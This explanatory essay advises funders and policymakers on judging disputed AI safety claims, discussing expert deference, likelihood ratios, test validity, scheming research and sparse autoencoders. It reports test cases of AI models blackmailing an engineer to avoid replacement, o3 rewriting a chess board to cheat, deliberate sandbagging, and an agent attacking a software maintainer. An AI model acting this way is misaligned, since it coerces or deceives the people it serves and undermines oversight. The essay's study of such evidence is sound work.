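# How funders and policymakers can weigh disputed technical claims in AI safety research

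## The problem of judging a technical dispute from outside

Specialists in AI safety research often disagree about what a result means, and sometimes about whether it means anything. Funders and public officials still have to act on these results when they decide which research gets money and which rules developers must follow, but most of them cannot check a disputed finding themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the general form of this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

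### Two decisions

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a grant-maker at a foundation is considering a proposal for a three-year, $20 million programme to build tools that detect deception by an AI system from what happens inside it. One respected researcher tells her that such tools already work well enough to build on, while another says that much simpler methods work just as well. Her board meets in two months, and if she has no recommendation by then, the team will go elsewhere.

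According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* mentions a Coefficient Giving grant of $160 million, its largest in the field, to the research group Timaeus after a merger. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences invited proposals on detecting deceptive AI behaviour, with a deadline of 26 May 2026 and decisions due that summer. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project and added that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment, so someone would have to judge whether the early results showed such progress.

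The other case is an adviser to a legislator. A committee votes in three weeks on a bill that would require developers to run certain safety tests before releasing an AI system. One scientist has told the committee that AI systems deceive the people who run them and that experiments have demonstrated this danger. A second has said that the same experiments do not demonstrate it. The adviser has to recommend a vote. He can read the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to inform policymakers. But as the Australian Department of Industry notes in its summary, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so he has to decide for himself which vote the evidence supports.

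Both of them can pay for expert advice, which an ordinary citizen reading about the same dispute usually cannot. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page describes a training placement at that funder whose tasks include interviewing outside experts, and the programme officer who supervises it used to be a safety researcher. They can also commission a test or, in the adviser's case, ask a government body to run one. Finally, they can attach conditions to funding or legislation. The UK government's AI Security Institute opened a fund in March 2025 that pays grant-holders monthly in arrears, and only after they report on agreed milestones. A legislator can write a similar condition into a bill. A member of Coefficient Giving's technical team points out in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that a grant-maker does more than accept or reject proposals.

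### What the specialists are arguing about

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its developers run a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, rather than writing the rules by hand. The result is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron's activity at any moment is a single number.

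Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why a model produced a given answer, so people call such systems black boxes. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network when it produces an output. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* page describes the hope that researchers who can inspect a model's internal reasoning, as well as its words, will be better at noticing when people are getting untrustworthy information.

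Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field now receives public money. The Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include the AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. A safety evaluation tests whether a system can do something dangerous or tends to behave harmfully. The grant-maker's dispute is about interpretability, and the adviser's is about what a safety evaluation showed.

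### Trust without the means to check

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains why it is bad advice to tell funders and policymakers to learn the subject. A non-specialist (philosophers say "novice") who accepts a specialist's claim usually has not done the research behind it, could not do it, cannot judge the specialist's evidence and may not even understand it. But the non-specialist can have a good reason to believe that the specialist has good reasons. Hardwig thinks that is enough to make the belief rational, because a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and untested opinions.

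Specialists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, also concludes that public decision-makers cannot avoid relying on experts and that telling them to master each field is no solution, though he worries that deference shuts down debate.

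Hardwig's advice is therefore to defer, which is good advice when specialists agree. When they are divided and nobody can rank them, he grants that a non-specialist has no method for settling the matter and must suspend belief or, if that is impossible, decide on an admittedly nonrational basis. This is not much help to someone with a board meeting in two months, since making no recommendation has the same effect as turning the proposal down. Goldman reports that in a 1991 paper Hardwig called this kind of trust blind, or in one place "at least partially blind". The 1985 paper does allow that a non-specialist may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is hiding a mistake, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues.

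Goldman took up the case for which Hardwig had no method. His "novice/2-expert problem" is whether a non-specialist can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other, and on what basis, without first becoming an expert. A general readiness to believe what people say is no help, because the experts contradict each other. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's statements with what they already know about the subject, but a non-specialist doesn't know enough to do this.

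Goldman compares the non-specialist to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good each witness's eyesight is. Similarly, a person who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's, a possibility that Hardwig's word "blind" leaves out.

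Philosophers also disagree about whether such second-hand reasons count as evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when an outsider learns that an expert has evidence for it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that for the outsider it is evidence. Both seem partly right, since the outsider now has more evidence even though the total evidence has not grown, and the outsider is the one who has to decide. In his calculations, Goldman treats an expert's opinion as evidence in Almassi's sense.

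Judging a dispute from outside also depends on what the non-specialist counts as expertise. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large number of true beliefs about a subject, many more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions about it. This definition is hard for an outsider to apply when the truth is in dispute. Hardwig ties expertise to sustained inquiry instead. Grundmann, in another paper called *Experts*, objects to defining expertise by true beliefs alone. He gives the case of a man who gets all his mathematics from a brilliant friend and is nearly always correct, but is not a mathematician. On this view, it is better to define experts as people who have more of the evidence and reason better from it. A grant-maker can partly assess this by asking which of her two researchers has run the experiments and which has only read about them.

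### Statements that anyone can check

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only specialists can check, and exoteric ones, which anyone can check, now or later. "This pattern of activity represents an intention to deceive" is esoteric. "The tool caught 18 of the 20 deceptions in the test, and a method that used only the model's text caught 17" is exoteric if somebody has run the test and published the scores.

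Many claims in AI safety use plain words but cannot be checked without training. Outsiders know at once that they cannot assess a claim full of technical vocabulary, but they may not realize this when the words are familiar. For example, "the model deceived its users" sounds like something a legislator could assess, but the committee's two scientists disagree about whether it did.

An esoteric statement can also become exoteric, meaning that non-specialists can check it. Goldman gives the example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether the prediction was correct, but on the day anyone there will be able to. Funders can sometimes arrange such a check themselves. Schmidt Sciences has planned a competition between "red" and "blue" teams in which the blue teams must use interpretability tools to reveal deceptive behaviours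 they have not been told about. Non-specialists will be able to check the score, but specialists will still have to judge whether deception in the contest resembles the deception that would matter in ordinary use.

### Five sources of evidence, and two more

Goldman lists five sources that a non-specialist might draw on:

- the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's;
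- agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by third parties who know the field, including the appraisals behind degrees and other credentials;
- evidence of interests and biases, such as a consulting contract or a reputation staked on the answer;
- track records, meaning how often each has been right before.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that non-specialists can use any of the five to decide which expert to trust. Goldman claims less for them than his critics sometimes suppose, and calls his conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". The list also describes what people ought to weigh, and Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, complain that it assumes a competent and unbiased non-specialist, when real ones vary a good deal. A grant-maker who has spent two years championing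 interpretability to her board, for example, is not neutral.

All five sources concern the experts, such as what they say, who agrees with them and what they stand to gain. Goldman did not mean the list to be complete, and decisions about AI research need two additions that concern the study itself. The first is whether the researchers measured the thing they are making claims about, or something easier that goes by the same name. The second is whether the study has controls, the comparisons that show what would have happened anyway. In interpretability, the usual control is a baseline, a simple or random method that a new method must beat before its result means anything.

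The adviser's case shows why these belong on the list. His two scientists disagree about what follows from the experiments, not about whether they took place or what the outputs were. Credentials and head-counts are only indirect evidence on that question. The field is also young, so few people in it have a long track record.

A funder also has more power than Goldman's juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. A funder can ask for a baseline comparison before releasing the money, and Schmidt Sciences did something close to this. In its call, it asked for interpretability tools that outperform baselines with no access to the model's weights, reasoning that a tool that looks inside the model should do better than one that cannot. It also wanted tools that work in realistic use, beyond the usual academic benchmarks, and invited negative results showing where methods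 that ignore the model's internals consistently do better.

Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise an objection, but only the experts can judge whether it is a good one. A grant-maker who asks about baselines may therefore get a fluent answer that she cannot assess. This limits the usefulness of both questions, but less so when there are two experts, because the rival is competent to judge the answer and has a strong incentive to say so if it is poor. Anyone who asks can also find out whether a control is missing altogether, though a badly chosen one is much harder to spot from outside.

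### How much a piece of evidence should count

That makes seven kinds of evidence, which will not always point the same way. The researcher with the stronger credentials may also have the larger stake in the result. As Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo observe, Goldman gives no details on how to combine his sources. He does use a tool that helps, the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

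likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The ratio works on odds. Multiply the odds before the evidence by the ratio, and the result is the odds after it.

Suppose the adviser starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that AI systems of a certain kind deceive the people who run them. A research group then reports an experiment in which one did. After asking about the controls, the adviser judges that such a result had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Dividing 60 by 20 gives a ratio of 3, and multiplying the even odds by 3 gives 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. A colleague who accepts the same ratio but began with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) arrives at 3 to 9, or 25%. The two still disagree about how likely the claim is, although they agree on how strongly the experiment supports it.

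If the experiment had no controls, and the set-up would have produced apparent deception 60% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the result would be equally likely either way and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The result should not change anyone's view of the claim, however striking the transcript. Good controls raise the ratio by making a positive result less likely when the claim is false.

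The other sources fit the same scheme. An endorsement from a scientist who would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Once the first expert's opinion has been counted, the opinion of a second expert who merely repeats it also has a ratio of 1. Goldman proves this for what he calls a blind follower. Further evidence multiplies the odds only by what it adds to the evidence already in hand.

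The percentages in such a calculation are judgments, and one careful person can put the ratio at 2 while another puts it at 5. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes them ask how likely they would have been to see the same evidence if the claim were false. The final figure alone also doesn't determine what to do. A 25% chance of a serious danger can be reason enough to require a cheap test, so the adviser and his more sceptical colleague might well recommend the same vote.

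## Whether the test supports the claim

A dispute about what an experiment shows, like the one between the adviser's two scientists, is easier than most for an outsider to judge. The claim and the description of the test are usually both in writing, so he can compare them.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, September 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reduces the comparison to three questions. What is the claim? What did the researchers test? Do the two match?

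Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is used to support, so the claim needs careful wording. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence, which they call constructs. A high score on a maths test is good evidence that a model could serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

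For abstract qualities, the main worry is construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people say it measures. A test of scientific reasoning has poor construct validity if a model can pass it just by being good at multiple-choice exams. Salaudeen and colleagues also ask whether a test covers all the relevant cases, whether its results agree with an established measure, whether they carry over to other settings, and what happens when people act on them.

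### How far one benchmark goes

Their main example is the benchmark GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a standard set of 448 test questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. Some developers have described a high score as graduate-level scientific reasoning.

The narrowest claim is that a high-scoring model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. Salaudeen and colleagues think GPQA mostly supports this, since experts curated the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests. They want more evidence for the broader claim that the model can answer such questions across specialised sciences in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering, and picking an answer from a list may not require much analysis. The broadest claim, that the model has a general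 ability to reason, is largely unsupported. Supporting it would require tests of several kinds of reasoning, including some outside science, such as logical puzzles, and a comparison with other established tests.

They call their scoring subjective, and another careful reader might score the middle claim more generously. Their verdict also concerns only what GPQA can show. A model that does well on GPQA may still have a general ability to reason, and other evidence may establish that.

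In their guide, Salaudeen and colleagues propose requiring developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before an AI system is used in a critical area such as healthcare. The adviser could add this requirement to the bill his committee is considering, regardless of which scientist is right.

### Four claims that one demonstration can suggest

Safety research often produces a demonstration rather than a benchmark score. Researchers build a situation, and an AI system does something alarming in it. Suppose the adviser reads a transcript in which a system lied to the person it was working for. He could draw four conclusions from it, each of which needs its own evidence: that a system can lie in this way, that it often does, that it will do so in ordinary use, or that it lied for a particular reason, such as to stop people from shutting it down.

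One case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, if the record is complete. For a claim that a system lied, the adviser would need to see the full instructions, because the researchers may have told it to lie or hinted that it should. He would also need some reason to think the false statement was more than an ordinary mistake.

A claim that the behaviour is common needs a count of how often it occurs, and a count from only a few runs leaves wide uncertainty. If a system lies in 10 of 20 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate goes from about 30% to 70%. If it lies in none of the 20, the interval still reaches up to 16%. The rate also applies only to the scenario tested. If researchers tried 50 scenarios and published only the one that produced lying, the published rate doesn't show how often the system lies across all 50.

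A system that often misbehaves in a test may rarely do so in ordinary use, because the tested situation may be rare. Suppose a system misbehaves in 80% of test runs of an office scenario, and that situation arises once in every ten million real tasks. The system would then misbehave about once in 12.5 million tasks, or 80 times a year if it handles a billion tasks annually. This estimate depends on how often the situation arises and whether the system acts the same way outside the test. Records of real use would help with both.

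Motive is the hardest thing to establish. The best evidence comes from removing the supposed motive and changing nothing else. For example, if a system lies just as often when nobody plans to shut it down, it was not lying to prevent a shutdown. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers often quote it as evidence of motive. It is some evidence, but Anthropic found that the written reasoning of its Claude models often leaves out important information that influenced what they did.

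### Scheming and the apes

These claims are easiest to confuse in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers do not share. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work in the field, at the UK's AI Security Institute, and take the danger seriously.

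The early results of the ape studies were promising. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently a new phrase made from signs she knew. A gorilla named Koko learned over 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, analysed them statistically, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a run of 16 signs begging for an orange, with little or no grammar. Nim might have been signing more or less at random until he got what he wanted, and most researchers had done nothing to rule this out. Funding for the ape studies disappeared after Terrace published his findings.

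Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of scheming research, each with a counterpart in this history. The first is that it relies on anecdotes. In a well-known story from the safety report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceive him. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much else the researcher suggested.

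Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition. Van der Weij and colleagues studied sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so, as any model that follows instructions would. Bondarenko and colleagues, who studied cheating at chess, counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though these could just have been bad moves. The chess study supports Summerfield and colleagues' criticism less than it seems to, because one of the models, o3, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and they accept that it cheated often.

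The criticism closest to the HAI guide is that these studies have no clear theory and therefore poor construct validity. Researchers have a definition of scheming but no agreed account of what would count as evidence for it. Many studies give a model two conflicting goals, such as solving every problem and shutting itself down, and report that it sometimes pursues the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert, give it information that another is better, and see whether its recommendation wavers. If it does, the original experiment alarmed people mostly because of its story.

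Finally, the critics say that researchers exaggerate their findings, especially by using words that imply beliefs and intentions. For example, Needham and colleagues titled a paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The models they studied could tell whether a transcript came from a test, which is different from recognizing that they were being tested themselves. Defenders of such words reply that deception by definition involves what the deceiver believes, so nobody can study it without using words for beliefs.

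Critics also worry that this language misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this experimentally on 815 people in the United States. Most read explanatory articles about AI, with or without human-like wording, and the wording made no substantial difference to their views on losing control of AI, jobs or safety testing. A separate group read articles warning of AI's dangers, and their views did shift. These results suggest that policymakers should worry less about human-like wording than about what an author predicts will happen. The experiment covered only one sitting, however, so Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that years of such language have a slower effect.

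### What the criticism leaves standing

Summerfield and colleagues do not think scheming is "impossible or even unlikely in future AI models". They give reasons to expect it: developers often specify goals loosely, which is known to produce unwanted behaviour, and models learn from text that is full of human schemes. They object that many of the experiments cannot settle the matter either way. This objection moves the likelihood ratio for those experiments closer to 1, so a reader who accepts it should go back towards the odds he had before reading them, but has no reason to go lower.

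They also reject the idea that, because scheming would be so dangerous, any sign of it should count as evidence. This seems right, since high stakes give the adviser a reason to act on weaker evidence but do not make an experiment more informative.

The researchers who run these tests have accepted much of this, particularly the need for controls when the claim is about how a model tends to behave. Their main reply is that some tests have another purpose. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation refutes the claim, however strange the situation. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* similarly argues that such tests are meant to show that a behaviour exists and what brings it out, not what is typical. It also suggests measuring how long people take to elicit the behaviour, which would give outsiders a rough idea of how far it is from normal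 use.

Later work has measured frequency more carefully. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each scenario 20 times on every model, had another AI model sort the transcripts into categories, and published the margins of error. They also tried similar versions of each scenario to see what changed the behaviour. They warn against ranking models by the results because they deliberately searched for failures and fitted some details to the models they were working with. A model may have a low rate only because they did not find the version of a scenario that makes it fail.

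One small dispute shows the limits of a control experiment. A research team reported that a model broke an explicit rule against doing arithmetic itself. When someone else repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, the violations stopped, which suggested that the model had been confused rather than scheming. Wainstock, one of the original researchers, replied that the rule had been clear all along and that ambiguity elsewhere in the instructions might trigger deliberate rule-breaking. Because the new instructions had changed several things at once, Wainstock proposed testing each change separately. Both sides accept the second result, and a non-specialist can see what the next experiment should be.

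### The blackmail demonstration

The best-known demonstration in this field is a test Anthropic described in May 2025 in the system card, or safety report, that it published with its model Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the scenario so that the model could only accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

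Anthropic's account of this was fairly restrained. The company reported that the model strongly preferred ethical methods where it had any, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, and that the extreme behaviour did not seem to affect what the model did in more ordinary circumstances. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, quotes the company's summary, in which extreme actions are "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The 84% rate and the word "rare" can both be accurate, because the rate comes from a single scenario and "rare" describes everything that Anthropic tried.

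A month later Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) lists rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers again stated the test's limits, writing that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real situations usually offer other options. But they also made stronger claims, taking the similarity between developers' models as a sign of "a more fundamental risk" and writing that the models had "calculated" harmful behaviour to be the best course. This last claim is about how the models arrived at the behaviour, which even a high blackmail rate cannot establish.

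Some journalists kept to what the test had shown. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), described an ability, and Fortune (2025) described the fictional company and the instruction about long-term consequences. Harvey (2025), in *When AI Goes Rogue*, wrote that every major model Anthropic tested had done the same thing, but the web page's title was "Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be". That title turns a result from 16 models in a constructed scenario into a prediction about all models.

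The test reached legislators within weeks. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida raised it at a House hearing in June 2025. In Britain, Lord Goldsmith told a House of Lords committee on 8 January 2026 that people had already had "a glimpse of what losing control looks like" (Hansard, 2026). He mentioned that this was an experiment, but not that the model had only two options. Three weeks later, the Bishop of Hereford told the Lords that early examples of "super AI" had "prioritised their own survival", even to the point of threatening their programmers with blackmail (Hansard, 2026). The bishop left out the fictional company and its emails and attributed a motive to the systems. This difference mattered because the bishop was arguing for an international moratorium.

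Critics objected to the set-up. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that the testers had staged a drama and left the model two ways to end it, so the threats were no surprise. In Salvaggio's view, the model made no decision and just continued the story as its prompt suggested. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point, and say that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material that the scenario was crafted to produce the behaviour. "Admit" is unfair, since the company had said much the same in the system card and in the remarks that Nolan quotes.

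Salvaggio is right that the rate depends heavily on the scenario, but the scenario cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that newer Claude models never resort to blackmail in this test. According to The Next Web (2026), this has been true of every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. If the prompt alone had determined the outcome, the newer models would have made the same threats. And a threat sent by a system with access to email is still a real threat, even if the system sent it because it fit the story.

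The follow-up also included experiments on where the behaviour came from. Anthropic had considered two explanations, that its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that the model had picked it up from the text it first learned from and later training had failed to remove it. The company now thinks the second is largely responsible, because nearly all of its alignment training at the time was ordinary chat, with no tasks in which a model acts through software tools. In one experiment, training on documents about good conduct and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This fits the idea that the model was following patterns in what it had read, and makes a settled drive for self-preservation a less natural explanation. Anthropic also notes that the models in most of these experiments finished their initial training before it published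 the blackmail study, so they could not have read about the test.

A score of zero needs as much scrutiny as a score of 84%. Anthropic found that training a model on situations very similar to the test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve the model's behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. After training of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic also says its checks cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

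The demonstration established that several companies' models could produce blackmail, and that they did so most of the time in this scenario. It did not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use. Incidents outside tests would be better evidence of that. Lynch and colleagues mention one in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack to make him change his mind. A single incident doesn't give a rate either, but this one was not staged as a test. The models made threats more often when the new system had different values, which suggests that values made some difference, but the 84% rate shows that they did not need such a conflict to make threats.

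### Questions to put to an author

The adviser can ask the following questions without knowing how a neural network works, and can ask the rival scientist to comment on the answers.

- Are you claiming that this can happen, that it happens often, that it will happen in ordinary use, or that you know why it happened?
- What exactly did you tell the system? Can I see the full instructions, and a typical transcript as well as the most striking one?
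- What else could the system have done in your scenario?
- How many scenarios did you try before you settled on this one, and how many times did you run it?
- What happens if you take away the supposed motive, or swap the menacing story for a dull one, and change nothing else?
- If the system did well, had its developer trained it on anything resembling the test?
- What result would have made you drop the claim?

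## Controls and replication: the dispute over sparse autoencoders

Even a test that matches its claim needs controls and replication. Replication means that others repeat the study, or that it is repeated on other models, to show whether the result holds outside the first experiment. Both matter to the grant-maker, whose two researchers disagree about whether tools for looking inside a model work any better than much simpler methods.

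Researchers have argued publicly about sparse autoencoders, which were for a time one of the most popular tools in interpretability. Anthropic reported impressive results with them in 2023 and 2024, and other laboratories invested heavily in them. Most comparisons with simpler or random methods came later, and sparse autoencoders did poorly in many of them.

### More concepts than neurons

The obvious way to read a network is one neuron at a time, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. (Some researchers argued in 2026 that most neurons are readable after all.)

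One hypothesis about why this happens, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. Each pattern is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. In a network with 512 neurons, at most 512 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and nearly perpendicular patterns interfere with each other only a little. This interference does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once, which is usually the case. For example, a sentence about the Byzantine Empire rarely also mentions DNA and basketball.

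If the hypothesis is right, researchers who want to know what a model represents have to find the directions, and no list of them exists.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a short list of active "features" drawn from a very long list of possible ones. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record its internal activity at each word or piece of a word. The autoencoder then processes each record in two steps. Its encoder works out how active each feature is, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original record from those features alone. In symbols:

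fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

- x is the recorded activity, a list of numbers.
- fᵢ is the activity of feature i, which is never negative, and n is the number of features.
- wᵢ and cᵢ are the encoder's weights and offset for feature i. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
- dᵢ is the direction that the decoder assigns to feature i, scaled to length 1, and b is a constant list of numbers.
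- x̂ is the rebuilt record, and ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the record and the rebuilt version.
- λ sets the size of the sparsity penalty, which charges the autoencoder for every bit of feature activity it uses.

Training adjusts w, c, d and b to make the loss as small as possible on average.

For example, suppose two neurons have activity (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity perfectly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, which makes the penalty 7λ, or by setting only the third feature to 5, which makes it 5λ. The penalty therefore makes training favour the one-feature description. Some later designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active features.

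Neither part of the loss measures whether a feature is meaningful or whether the language model uses it. A person or another language model labels the feature afterwards by describing what the passages that activate it most have in common. An autoencoder could therefore achieve a low loss and have features with sensible labels without having found the concepts that the language model uses.

### What Anthropic reported in 2023 and 2024

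Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activity and focused on one with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the text, but 81% of the word pieces that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Other features responded to DNA sequences and to Hebrew.

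The team had picked these examples because they were easy to analyse, so it also checked whether the typical feature made sense. One team member rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. When the team replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer gave to its predictions.

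As a control, they also shuffled the trained model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features each responded to a single word, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the text alone would produce. This was a good control, but they judged the result by eye, on a model far smaller than any in commercial use.

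Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on each word piece. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They also found features connected with deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, which suggested that the method might one day help with safety.

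Templeton and colleagues warned that finding a feature for lying does not show that a model lies, and that their list of features was incomplete. For example, Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. In their largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million word pieces. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features much easier to interpret. That comparison does little to show whether the features came from what the model had learned.

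### Autoencoders on untrained networks

In January 2025 a group at the University of Bristol returned to the random-network control, with larger models and automatic scoring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a family of open language models called Pythia, with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

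- the ordinary trained model;
- a version with random numbers in place of all its weights;
- a similar version that kept the original table of numbers representing each word piece;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every word piece, which should make its features impossible to interpret.

For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activated the feature. It then tried to use the description to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test, and a perfect score is 1.

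In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version fed noise scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues point out that this agrees with the result from Bricken and colleagues, whose control had worked on a very small network. The earlier control was sound, but its result did not carry over to bigger models.

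A random network can produce readable features because its input text already has structure. The network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still learn a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few word pieces at every depth they examined. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for more abstract concepts would. So the autoencoders probably did find something the trained networks had learned, but the usual score did not reflect it.

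### A practical task

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if the method was going to serve ambitious purposes later, it should already do something useful now. So they looked for a task that people cared about for other reasons, and chose detecting users who were asking a model for help with something harmful.

The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools for examining a model's internals. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, including types of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data.

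The linear probe was nearly perfect even on new prompts, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. The researchers had expected it to do well on familiar prompts but the autoencoder to have the advantage on new ones, because they thought a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Detectors using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data properly. Detectors using about 20 features could, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Extra training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

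One qualification is that the autoencoders indirectly helped the linear probe. The team had noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and used autoencoder features to clean up the data. This removed a misleading pattern that the probe would probably have learned too. Smith and colleagues also offer several possible explanations for the autoencoders' failure, including that their autoencoders were poor or that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of the model's own concepts. In the latter case, even a perfect autoencoder might not have outperformed the probe.

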